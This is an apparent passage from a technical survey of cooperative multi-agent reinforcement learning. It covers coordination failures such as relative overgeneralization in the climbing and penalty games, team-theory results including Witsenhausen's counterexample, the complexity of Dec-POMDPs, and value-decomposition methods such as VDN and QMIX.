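Claus and Boutilier observed this climb in 1998, in runs of 2,500 rounds. To test whether seeing each other's actions helps agents, they compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which see what their partner did after each round and keep a Q-value for every joint action. A joint-action learner also has a simple teammate model. It counts how often its partner has played each action and assumes those frequencies will continue. To value one of its own actions, it averages the Q-values of the joint actions that include it, weighted by these frequencies.

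Both learners use Boltzmann exploration, which has the same form as log-linear learning. Each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a "temperature" that falls over time. With its averages from the table above, agent 1 would play c in 36 per cent of rounds at T = 100, 59 per cent at T = 10 and more than 99.99 per cent at T = 1.

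Claus and Boutilier first tried a game with two equally good plans. Two agents each chose between two actions, and they earned 10 if their choices matched and nothing if they didn't. Over 100 trials, both kinds of learner coordinated within 50 rounds, and about half the trials ended at each plan. The joint-action learners did only slightly better.

Joint-action learners had much more information than independent learners, but they discarded most of it when choosing actions. In the climbing game, a joint-action learner may know that (a, a) yields 11. Yet if its partner has played all three actions equally often, it still values a at −6.33, the same value an independent learner reaches without observing its partner's actions. Both choose by average payoff, which obscures the fact that a is part of the best joint outcome.

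Long memories can make joint-action learners slower to adapt. Suppose agent 2 has played c for 1,000 rounds and then switches to b. Agent 1 should follow at once, but its counts are still mostly c. It will prefer b only once b makes up five sixths of agent 2's past actions, which takes another 5,000 rounds. Claus and Boutilier noted this drawback and had promising early results with learners that count only recent rounds.

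Claus and Boutilier then used the penalty game to test how the penalty for a mismatch, k, affects the outcome. Against a partner who chooses at random, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 and b averages 2/3, so b has the highest average whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, the averages are −30 for a and c and 0.67 for b. As k fell from 0 to −100, the learners became less likely to end at one of the two optima, and at −100 Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that they would settle on (b, b), which has a reward of 2.

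### What the convergence theorem promises

Claus and Boutilier also stated a theorem about where such learners end up. It has four conditions:

- The learning rate α shrinks over time, slowly enough that the rates add up to infinity but fast enough that their squares do not.
- Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
- At every step, each action has some chance of being chosen.
- The probability that an agent picks anything other than its current favourite goes to zero.

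Under these conditions, the probability that the agents are playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1 for both kinds of learner. The argument for this is informal. If the agents are not at an equilibrium, at least one of them has a better reply, and eventually it will try that reply often enough, while the others keep their strategies fixed, to notice that it is better. Leaving an equilibrium usually requires a burst of exploration by one or more agents, which becomes less likely as exploration declines.

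The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach; in the climbing game, it covers (b, b) as well as (a, a). The proof needs exploration to fade so that the agents stay at an equilibrium, but this also keeps them at the inferior one if they reach it. Fading exploration also slows their approach to an equilibrium, because each step depends on exploratory moves that are becoming rarer. Claus and Boutilier doubted that the guarantee would be very useful in complicated games, and went on to test exploration rules that favour actions with a high best-case payoff.

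How fast exploration fades can greatly affect whether independent learners reach the best joint outcome. Matignon and colleagues tested plain independent learners in 500 trials per game. With a carefully tuned temperature schedule, the learners reached an optimum of the penalty game in 97 per cent of trials at k = −100, where Claus and Boutilier had expected almost no success. Changing a single setting of the schedule could make them fail. In the climbing game, the same kind of learner, also tuned, reached the optimum in only 16 per cent of trials.

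Slow cooling probably works in the penalty game because a partner's preference for one of the two optimal actions, a and c, lowers the expected payoff of the other. If the partner plays a slightly more often than c, a's expected payoff exceeds c's by 110 times the difference in probability. At high temperatures the agents barely react to this. If exact averages replace each agent's estimates, the threshold is a temperature of about 25. Below it, a small preference for a or c in one agent produces a larger one in the other, and both move towards (a, a) or (c, c) while still trying every action. Agents that cool quickly settle on b before this can happen. The climbing game has no second optimum, so slow cooling doesn't favour a in the same way.

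### Relative overgeneralization

The preference for c in the climbing game is an instance of a general effect that researchers first described in evolutionary computing. In cooperative coevolution, a program evolves each part of a solution in a separate population and scores each candidate part by combining it with parts from the other populations. The winning parts tended to do reasonably well with the average partner but were not the best with the ideal one. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* calls these parts "jacks-of-all-trades". Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, named the effect relative overgeneralization.

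Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give a precise definition for games. Relative overgeneralization occurs when agents prefer a suboptimal Nash equilibrium to an optimal one because each agent's action in the suboptimal equilibrium does better when its teammates act arbitrarily. Let M be the better equilibrium and N the worse one, and let i_M and i_N be agent i's parts of them. Then for each agent

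Σ_j r(i_M, j) < Σ_j r(i_N, j),

where the sums run over all the actions j that the teammate might take.

The effect doesn't require penalties. In Wei and Luke's example, the worst reward is zero.

| Wei and Luke's game | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Action a has an average reward of 3.33, b 3.67 and c 4.33, so agents that start by choosing at random move to (c, c) and stay there, where they receive 7 instead of 10. If they judged each action by its best reward instead of its average, they would choose a.

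Wei and Luke point out that the effect needs at least three actions per agent, which may be why researchers who tested their learners on tiny games overlooked it for so long. In a game with two actions per agent, let A be the reward for the better equilibrium, B the reward for the worse one, and C and D the rewards for the two mismatches. For both agents to prefer the worse equilibrium on average, A + C would have to be less than B + D, and A + D less than B + C. Adding these inequalities gives 2A < 2B, which contradicts A being the reward for the better equilibrium.

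An extra action can lead agents to settle on a safe but inferior equilibrium even if it duplicates an existing action. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2024) uses a game in which two agents earn 3 if both play *a*, −6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Action *a* is the best reply when the partner plays it with a probability above 2/5. The agents also have actions *b* and *c*, which are identical in this game. A random partner therefore plays *a* only a third of the time, and both agents learn to avoid it. Without *c*, a random partner would play *a* half the time, and both agents would learn to play it. Real tasks usually offer many more ways to miss a joint plan than to carry it out, which lowers the chance that an exploring teammate will do its part.

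The climbing game, the standard test for relative overgeneralization, fits Wei and Luke's definition only loosely. Agent 1's average for b is lower than its average for a, so it does not initially prefer b. It is first drawn to c, which belongs to no deterministic equilibrium, and best replies then lead the agents to (b, b). Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) describe these two stages in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

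### Shadowed equilibria

Matignon and colleagues use a related idea that looks at the worst case instead of the average. Write U(π) for the expected long-run reward of a joint policy π. An equilibrium π̄ is shadowed by another joint policy π̂ in a given state if some agent i has a policy πᵢ for which

U(πᵢ, π̄₋ᵢ) < min U(πⱼ, π̂₋ⱼ),

where the minimum is over every agent j and every policy πⱼ it could switch to. In words, one agent's deviation from π̄ can cost the team more than any single deviation from π̂ would. Here π̂ need not be an equilibrium. In the climbing game, the worst result of a lone deviation is −30 from (a, a), −30 from (b, b) and 0 from (c, c), so (c, c) shadows both equilibria.

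Relative overgeneralization and shadowed equilibria overlap a good deal, and Palmer and colleagues treat the first as a result of the second. Taken literally, however, the definitions allow either to occur without the other. In Wei and Luke's game, the worst deviation from (a, a) yields 0, and so does the worst deviation from (c, c), so (c, c) does not shadow (a, a), but the agents still overgeneralize. In the penalty game with k = −1, (b, b) shadows both optima, but a and c each average 3 against a random partner and b only 0.67, so learners have no reason to prefer b. For agents that average their rewards, the average payoff better predicts where they will start, while the worst-case payoff measures how badly a single mistake can hurt them at each equilibrium.

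In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura define an individual action as shadowing a joint action if it is the agent's best choice given how the others behave, even though every joint action that includes it is worse than the shadowed one. They prove that a team plays optimally if each agent gives a best reply to the others, no individual action shadows the best joint action, and only one joint action is best.

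Fulda and Ventura also list joint-action learning as a cure for shadowing, which seems to conflict with Claus and Boutilier's results. The difference is that Claus and Boutilier's agents judge each of their own actions by its average value, and seeing teammates' actions helps once an agent stops doing this. Fulda and Ventura's learner also keeps a table of joint values, but it looks up the highest one and makes an action more likely only when that action has just earned a reward at least that high.

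### Other obstacles and the errors they cause

Matignon and colleagues list shadowed equilibria as one of five obstacles that independent learners face. The other four can also keep a team from its optimum, but they cause different mistakes.

Teammates keep changing while an agent learns, so its estimates go out of date. Suppose agent 1 in the climbing game has learned that b earns 0, which was true while agent 2 played c. Agent 2 then switches to b, and b now earns agent 1 a payoff of 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1 has to try b 19 times before its estimate for b passes the 6 it gets from c. If it explores in 5 per cent of rounds, that takes more than 1,000 rounds, and by then agent 2 may have switched again. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate Q-values, can make this worse, because the networks often train on stored experiences from before the teammates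 changed their behaviour.

Noise from exploration causes an error that more data will not correct. Even if agent 2 has settled on b, its random moves still affect agent 1's averages. At an exploration rate of 10 per cent, agent 1 earns 5.77 on average from c and 5.53 from b. Both estimates are accurate, but they lead agent 1 to choose c, although b will be better once agent 2 stops exploring. Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem. They add that an agent that adapts too quickly to a teammate's random move can unsettle the rest of the team.

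Random rewards make it hard to tell luck from good teamwork. In one version of the climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. An agent that averages its rewards does no worse in the long run, although it needs more samples. Remembering only the best reward for each action is the simplest cure for relative overgeneralization, but in this game it makes an agent value b at 14 and wrongly prefer it to a, whose reward never exceeds 11.

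When a game has several optima, as the penalty game does, agents with correct estimates can still fail to coordinate because they may aim for different optima. This was the easiest obstacle for the learners Matignon and colleagues tested. Every algorithm, including those with no special means of breaking ties, found an optimum in all 500 trials at k = 0. Reducing exploration over time was apparently enough, since once one agent happens to favor an optimum, the other has a reason to match it.

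Palmer and colleagues tested several of these obstacles together in a larger game built on the climbing table. Two simulated firefighters move around a grid, pick equipment and put out a fire, and their reward depends on whether their choices fit together. The learners were two kinds of neural network, both of which give less weight to bad results because a teammate's early mistakes may have caused them. They mostly found the better joint policies when each could see the other while choosing, but settled on inferior ones when they had to choose out of each other's sight. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners had much less useful information, because they saw their partner's action only after committing to their own.

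### Two hills instead of a table

Many tasks call for a quantity, such as a steering angle or a force, instead of a choice from a list. The usual test game here is the "max of two quadratics". Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, define it for two agents that choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1. The reward is the larger of two hills,

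H₁ × (1 − 16(x − X₁)²/S₁ − 16(y − Y₁)²/S₁) and
H₂ × (1 − 16(x − X₂)²/S₂ − 16(y − Y₂)²/S₂).

Each H is a hill's height, each (X, Y) is the position of its peak, and each S is its breadth. In the standard setting, the inferior hill is 50 high, with its peak at (1/4, 1/4) and a breadth of 1.6. The better hill is three times as high, with its peak at (3/4, 3/4), but its breadth is only 1/32.

With these numbers, the better hill determines the reward in only about 1.4 per cent of the square. If agent 2 picks y at random, x = 1/4 earns agent 1 about −23 on average and x = 3/4 about −116. This is relative overgeneralization again. The lower hill looks better to agent 1 because it is broad, just as action c looks better in the climbing game because it is safe.

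Continuous actions add a second difficulty. Programs usually handle them with policy gradients, which change the policy in small steps that raise the expected reward. An agent with a table of three actions will occasionally try (a, a) by chance, but one that takes small steps up the broad hill may never sample the narrow one.

Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, tested this on a version of the game with an inferior peak worth 0 and a better one worth 10. They used MADDPG, then a leading method, in which agents train with shared access to a "critic", a network that estimates the value of joint actions. In 50 runs, MADDPG never reached the better peak. Although the critic could in principle tell the two peaks apart, MADDPG updates each agent's policy using teammate actions drawn from a store of past play. It therefore averages over what the teammate used to do,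 much as Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners did.

Wei and colleagues' own method reached the better peak in 72 per cent of runs. Each agent learns a probability distribution over joint actions instead of only its own, draws a joint action from it, and carries out its part. The distribution starts out wide, so that the agents search the whole square, and narrows to a single point late in training. This is close to what a team reasoner does, which is to find the best joint action and then do their part. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of quantities each agent has to model grows with the size of the team. The test had only two agents, one state and one number per agent.

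### What researchers still report

All of these experiments date from before 2025, and most of the algorithms in them are now outdated, but the preference for safe equilibria persists. Lin and colleagues still used the climbing and penalty games in December 2025, and describe the climbing game as one where naive exploration easily leads to inferior equilibria. *QSIM*, from February 2026, uses the climbing game to test whether learners can escape a local optimum, and notes that many algorithms fail to stay at the optimum or get stuck at safer outcomes. These remarks explain why the researchers chose the games, so they are evidence of what the field regards as hard more than new findings.

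*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct test. Two agents move on a four-by-four grid, one controlling the horizontal position and the other the vertical. The best policy is to go to the cell (2, 2) and stay, but if either agent slips to a neighbouring position, both lose 10. The cell (4, 4) gives a smaller reward, but a slip there does not bring this loss. Agents that maximised ordinary expected reward spent most of their time at (4, 4), whereas agents whose updates gave extra weight to good outcomes went to (2, 2).

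Zhang and colleagues computed the values exactly rather than having the agents estimate them from samples, so too little data can't explain the failure. The values were correct for a teammate that still acted partly at random, and the agents ended up in the inferior cell by following them.

The effect was much weaker in their second task, where two agents tilt a table to keep a ball in the centre. Over ten runs, plain independent learners scored 167.1 on average and the best optimistic version scored 169.2. This gain of just over 1 per cent was smaller than the typical variation between runs of the plain learner. Relative overgeneralization seems to cause large losses only in tasks like the grid, where a good joint plan lies next to heavy penalties. Randomness in the environment also remains an obstacle, because Zhang and colleagues derive their sample-based method only for environments where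 the same joint action always leads to the same next state.

*Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to work alone whenever a task allows it. Working alone has the same attraction as action c in the climbing game, because its reward depends less on what the teammate does. *Certifying cooperation* also points out that a recent generator of kitchen layouts for Overcooked, a cooking game often used to study cooperation, doesn't guarantee at any difficulty level that cooking and delivering the meals takes more than one agent. A high score on these layouts may therefore come from one agent doing all the work, so it isn't reliable evidence of teamwork.

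## Private information and the cost of computing the optimum

Even agents that know the game perfectly and have agreed on a plan can fall short of what their combined knowledge would allow if each sees something the others do not.

Suppose each of two agents tosses a fair coin that only it can see, then answers 0 or 1. If both coins show heads, the team scores 1 when the answers differ. In every other case, it scores 1 when the answers match. A controller who saw both coins could score 1 every time.

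The agents cannot do this separately, because neither knows whether the other has heads. Each needs a rule that fixes one answer for heads and one for tails. Write a_H and a_T for agent 1's two answers, and b_H and b_T for agent 2's. To score 1 every time, the rules would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Coins | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tails, tails | a_T = b_T |
| Tails, heads | a_T = b_H |
| Heads, tails | a_H = b_T |
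| Heads, heads | a_H ≠ b_H |

The first three rows require all four answers to be equal, which contradicts the last row. Every pair of rules fails in at least one of four equally likely cases, so the best possible average is 3/4. The agents achieve it by always answering 0. Randomising doesn't help here either.

The optimum here is a set of rules that map observations to actions, not a single joint action. While the coins stay private, they don't help the agents, but pooling them would raise the score from 3/4 to 1.

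Whether private information is worth using can depend on the penalty for failing to coordinate. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. If they could pool their signals, they would average 6. If they can't and the penalty is −2, their best plan is for each to follow their own signal, which averages 5.36. If the penalty is −20, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, which averages 0.

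### Person-by-person optimality

Marschak and Radner founded team theory to study problems in which people with different information serve one objective. Its central concept is person-by-person optimality. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2018) defines a set of rules as person-by-person optimal if no agent can improve the team's expected result by changing only its own rule. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each "action" is a whole rule, so every team optimum is person-by-person optimal.

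The converse fails for the rescuers when the penalty is −20. Suppose both follow their signals. A rescuer with a left signal expects −0.4 from the left door and −13.6 from the right, because its partner has probably gone left as well. Neither can improve on −0.4 by changing its choice alone, but they would average 0 if both ignored their signals and always chose the same door.

Radner found conditions that rule this out, in work that Radner and Marschak circulated in 1955 as *Team Decision Problems* and that Radner published in 1962. Team theorists usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. The theorem covers static teams, in which no agent's action affects what another observes, and it requires that:

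- the cost is a convex and differentiable function of the joint action, for almost every state of the world;
- the expected cost has a finite lower bound;
- the expected cost is locally finite, which roughly means that it stays finite after small changes to the rules;
- the rules are stationary: given what an agent observes, a tiny change in its action has no first-order effect on the expected cost.

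Rules that meet these conditions are a team optimum. Stationarity means that a small change by any one agent has no first-order effect on the expected cost. Because the cost is differentiable, the first-order effect of a joint change is the sum of these individual effects, so it is also zero. Because the cost is convex, if another set of rules had a lower expected cost, a small joint step towards it would lower the cost to first order, so no such set exists.

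Even when the joint objective is convex, agents can get stuck at a point that none of them can improve alone but that is not the joint optimum. Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y to minimize 2|x − y| + |x + y|. The minimum is 0, at (0, 0). At (1, 1) the value is 2, but an agent that lowers its number alone by d reduces the second term by d and increases the first by 2d. The agents are stuck because the function is not differentiable along x = y.

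Krainak and colleagues later replaced local finiteness with a milder condition, as Sanjari and Yüksel recount. If the cost is strictly convex, only one solution is person-by-person optimal, according to *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014). When the cost is also quadratic and all random quantities are normally distributed, the optimal rules are linear.

A reward table can have a separate, lower peak, like the one at (L, L) in Hi-Lo. A convex cost rules this out because it corresponds to a concave reward, which cannot have such a peak.

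Convexity also makes some team problems easier to compute. *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) relaxes the problem by letting every agent use all the information, but puts a price on making a decision depend on facts the agent could not observe in the original problem. It proves that there are prices at which the optimum of the original problem also solves the relaxed one. The result holds for convex teams in which decisions do not change the probabilities of events, and in which later agents know whatever the agents they depend on knew.

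### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed what can go wrong when one agent's action affects what another agent sees. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, describe the problem as follows. Nature draws a number X₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Agent 1 sees X₀ and shifts it to X₁. Agent 2 sees X₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and has to estimate X₁. The team minimises

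J = k² E[(X₁ − X₀)²] + E[(X₁ − estimate)²],

where k sets the price of shifting.

With Witsenhausen's values, σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best pair of linear rules has a cost of about 0.96. This pair is person-by-person optimal because each agent's best response to a linear rule is also linear. If agent 2's estimate is linear, agent 1's cost is quadratic, so its best shift is linear. If agent 1's shift is linear, X₁ is normally distributed, so agent 2's best estimate is linear.

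A different pair of rules has less than half the total cost. Agent 1 moves every positive X₀ to 5 and every negative one to −5, and agent 2 works out which value agent 1 chose. The noise is almost never large enough to make agent 2 mistake one for the other, so the total cost is about 0.404, nearly all of it from shifting X₀. Agent 1's action now also serves as a message. Neither agent gains by switching to this scheme alone, because agent 2's linear estimate would make poor use of the message if only agent 1 switched, and choosing between 5 and −5 would be a poor estimate if only agent 2 did.

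Radner's theorem does not apply because the team is not static. Agent 1's rule affects agent 2's observation, so the cost is no longer convex in the two rules together. If agent 2 could also see X₀, the cost could be brought to zero by having agent 1 leave X₀ unchanged and agent 2 report it. More generally, Ho and Chu proved that linear rules remain optimal in teams with quadratic costs and normally distributed variables if any agent whose observation depends on another's action also knows everything the other agent knew.

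Lu and Li found exactly when linear rules are optimal in Witsenhausen's problem, a question that had been open for decades. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, far above Witsenhausen's k of 0.2.

Below the threshold, an optimum exists, but agent 1's optimal rule cannot consist of finitely many linear pieces or steps, because the ratio of X₁ to X₀ does not approach a limit as X₀ grows. Rules of that form may still come very close to optimal, as Lu and Li prove nothing about how far they fall short.

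*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) approaches the problem through two equations that person-by-person optimal rules must satisfy. In its numerical solutions, too, linear rules do better for some parameters and nonlinear rules for others. But solving such equations doesn't prove that a solution is the best one, because the inferior linear pair is also person-by-person optimal.

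### How hard the optimum is to compute

Planning can be hard even when each agent makes only one decision. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, asked whether two agents who cannot communicate have rules that always lead to compatible decisions. If each agent has two options, an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. In the coin game, for example, each condition fixes one answer once another is known, so following the chain quickly reveals the contradiction. If one agent has three options, the question is NP-complete. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that it is also NP-complete for three or more agents with two options each. A discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete as well, according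 to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*.

The standard model for longer tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a Markov game with a shared reward in which the agents may not see the state. After each joint action, every agent receives its own observation, with probabilities that depend on that action and the new state. An agent's policy assigns an action to each sequence of observations it could receive. The agents maximise their expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. If the agents' combined observations always reveal the state, the model is a Dec-MDP.

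A single agent with incomplete information can replace its history with a belief, a probability for each state. In a team this isn't enough, because an agent must also predict what its teammates will do, which depends on observations it never saw. The planner therefore has to choose an action for each possible history. With two agents, two actions and two possible observations per step, Garrido-Merchán counts 16,384 deterministic joint policies over three steps and about 10⁶¹⁶ over ten.

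Cleverer search cannot avoid this growth in general. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a given total is NEXP-complete. The result holds for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. Some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the complete ones, which are the hardest, have none either. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most experts believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

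The proof resembles a huge version of the coin game. It starts from the puzzle of tiling a square board so that neighbouring tiles fit together, where the board can be exponentially larger than the puzzle's description. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, who then names a tile for it. The team avoids a penalty only if the tiles match when the squares are the same and fit when they are neighbours. The agents can be sure of avoiding it only if their rules describe one correct tiling of the whole board, so finding the best joint policy would solve the puzzle.

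| Problem | Difficulty of finding the optimum |
|---|---|
| One-shot reward table | One pass through the entries |
| Several steps, every agent sees the state | Polynomial in the number of states times the number of joint actions |
| One agent with incomplete observations | PSPACE-complete for a horizon shorter than the number of states |
| Dec-MDP in which only the reward links the agents | NP-complete |
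| Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete for a horizon shorter than the number of states |
| Dec-POMDP with an infinite horizon | Undecidable: no algorithm solves every case |

PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. For longer finite horizons, the decentralised problems are at least as hard as the table shows, but Bernstein and colleagues did not determine their exact complexity class.

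In the NP-complete case, each agent fully observes its own part of the state, and no agent's actions affect another's part. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that giving the agents a goal to reach does not by itself make the general problem easier. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the agents are independent, they share a single goal state, and all actions have equal cost.

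Recent work has not overturned these results. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) still describes finding exact solutions as NEXP-complete, and notes that the hardness extends to approximate ones. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, reduce the computation needed for additional agents when many agents are interchangeable, by counting how many follow each policy instead of tracking which ones do. This helps with large teams, but the general problem is already NEXP-complete with two agents.

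These statements describe the worst case, and a particular task may be much easier. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks for learning programs, and proposes measuring how much private observations and coordination matter for solving each one.

### The fictitious coordinator

A planner can turn the team's problem into a problem for one agent by choosing rules for the agents to follow instead of choosing their actions directly. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) introduces an imaginary coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. Because good actions also depend on private information, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule that maps that agent's private information to an action. The agents then apply their prescriptions mechanically.

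In the coin game, the agents have no common information beyond the rules. The coordinator chooses one of four prescriptions for each agent, so it compares 16 pairs and finds that the best pairs score 3/4. In longer tasks, it keeps a probability for every combination of state and private information, and updates these probabilities as the agents gain common information. It then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with incomplete observations, which standard step-by-step methods can solve. The coordinator's best plan scores the same as the agents' best separate rules, because every set of separate rules corresponds to a plan for the coordinator and vice versa.

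The method can require a lot of computation because there are so many prescriptions to consider. An agent with m possible pieces of private information and n actions has nᵐ prescriptions. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three agents with eight private observations and four actions have 65,536 prescriptions each, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step. The method is therefore practical mainly when the agents observe most things in common and have little private information.

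The agents don't need a real coordinator, because each knows the common information and can do the coordinator's calculation itself, then follow its own prescription. But they must also break ties in the same way, as in the penalty game. Eight of the 16 pairs in the coin game are optimal, and if the agents choose different ones, so that one always answers 0 and the other always answers 1, they average 1/4 instead of 3/4.

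## Training together with shared critics and divided values

Agents that must act separately can still be trained together, usually in a simulator where the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, and often the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. This arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, is now standard in the field. Like the fictitious coordinator, it produces rules for separate agents from a central point of view, but it learns them from experience.

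An algorithm that trains the agents together can record that (a, a) earns 11 and (a, b) loses 30 in the climbing game, but this doesn't guarantee that the agents will find the optimum. Each agent still has to choose its own action, so the outcome depends on how the algorithm uses the values of joint actions to guide separate choices. The most common methods either average these values over the teammates' behaviour or restrict them to a form that separate agents can use, and both can miss the optimum.

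### Shared critics

In an actor-critic method, each agent has a policy, called the actor, and a network, called the critic, that estimates the reward that follows an action. The higher the critic's estimate for an action, the more likely training makes that action. The agents need the critic only during training, so they can all share one that takes the joint action as input.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such a critic changes each agent's policy in the same direction, on average, as a private critic would. Let ∇log π₁(a₁) be the change to agent 1's policy that makes action a₁ more likely. With a shared critic Q, agent 1's expected update is

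E[Q(a₁, a₂) ∇log π₁(a₁)].

The second factor does not depend on a₂, so averaging over agent 2's actions replaces Q(a₁, a₂) with its mean given a₁, which is what a private critic learns. A private critic does this averaging while it learns values, whereas with a shared critic it happens later, when the policy changes. The proof assumes that both critics are accurate.

In the climbing game, two agents that start by choosing at random therefore prefer c, whichever critic they use. Lyu and colleagues ran each version 50 times and report that both versions converged to (c, c), which earns 5. A single controller choosing both actions always found (a, a). The agents stayed at (c, c) although it is not an equilibrium, probably because by then they had almost stopped trying other actions. A policy gradient hardly changes the probability of an action the agent rarely takes.

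A shared critic also makes individual updates noisier. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, two agents make breakfast and receive a reward of 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for other combinations. If the second agent picks its drink at random, a private critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5, while a shared critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on the drink. The average is the same, but the first agent needs more samples to estimate it with a shared critic.

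If the critic receives the true state but the agents do not, the updates can be wrong on average. Gathering information has no value when the state is already known, so a critic that uses only the state can undervalue actions such as looking around first. Lyu and colleagues recommend also giving the critic the agents' histories, which removes this bias.

The shared critic records that (a, a) earns 11, but averaging discards that information. Pareto Actor-Critic instead uses a joint critic to value each agent's action as if the agent's teammates will choose the actions that go best with it.

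### Dividing a joint value into individual ones

The other approach learns a joint Q-value, Q_tot, but builds it out of one value function Qᵢ per agent. After training, each agent looks up its own values and takes the action with the highest one. This works only if the individually best actions together form the best joint action:

argmax Q_tot(a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ)).

Under the Individual-Global-Max condition, the best joint action combines each agent's individually highest-valued action. This greatly reduces the computation needed for learning. Seven agents with six actions each have 279,936 joint actions, but finding the best one takes only seven searches, each through six numbers.

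The condition applies to the learned values, not the true rewards, so if Q_tot ranks the wrong joint action first, the agents will carry it out.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced the simplest method that meets the condition, VDN, which adds the individual values:

Q_tot = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

Value decomposition networks (VDN) add up the agents' individual values, and the sum is largest when each agent's value is largest. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that training compares the sum with the shared reward, so the agents never need individual rewards. In the 2017 experiments, VDN did much better than either independent learners or one central learner.

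A sum is more restrictive than necessary. *QMIX* (2018) pointed out that any increasing function of the individual values also meets the condition, and that even this is sufficient without being necessary. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the method works. A "mixing network" combines the individual values using weights that are never negative, so that

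∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Raising one agent's value can then never lower the joint value. A second network sets the mixing weights from the true state, so an agent's contribution can count more in some states than in others. The agents use neither network during execution.

### Why neither can represent the climbing table

If the joint value is a sum of per-agent values, the difference in value between two of agent 1's actions must be the same whatever agent 2 does. In the climbing game, agent 1's action a earns 41 more than b if agent 2 plays a, and 37 less if agent 2 plays b. QMIX allows the size of the difference to vary but not its sign, so apart from ties, each agent's ranking of its actions must stay the same whatever its teammates do. Agent 1's ranking of a and b reverses, so neither a sum nor QMIX can reproduce the game's payoff table.

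An inexact table can still lead to the right choice. Hi-Lo has the same reversal, since H is better against H and L is better against L, but the sum that best fits its four rewards still gives (H, H) the highest value, 1.25. In the climbing game, the best-fitting sum leads to the wrong choice if all nine joint actions occur equally often in training, as the following table shows.

| Best sum for the climbing game | a | b | c |
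|---|---|---|---|
| a | -9.2 | -8.6 | -1.2 |
| b | -10.6 | -9.9 | -2.6 |
| c | 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.8 |

VDN would thus estimate the value of the optimum as −9.2 instead of 11, and that of (c, c) as 8.8 instead of 5. Each agent ranks its actions as an independent learner would, because when all joint actions are sampled equally often, the best-fitting sum depends only on each action's average reward.

QMIX's more flexible mixing doesn't find the optimum here either. Any increasing function that ranks (a, a) first has a total squared error of at least 1,460 over the nine cells, because it must also rate a above b and c against a partner who plays b. An increasing function that ranks (c, c) first can have an error just below 1,000. A learner that minimises this error will therefore fail to rank the best cell first, because it fits the other cells better that way, even with perfect data and unlimited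 computing power.

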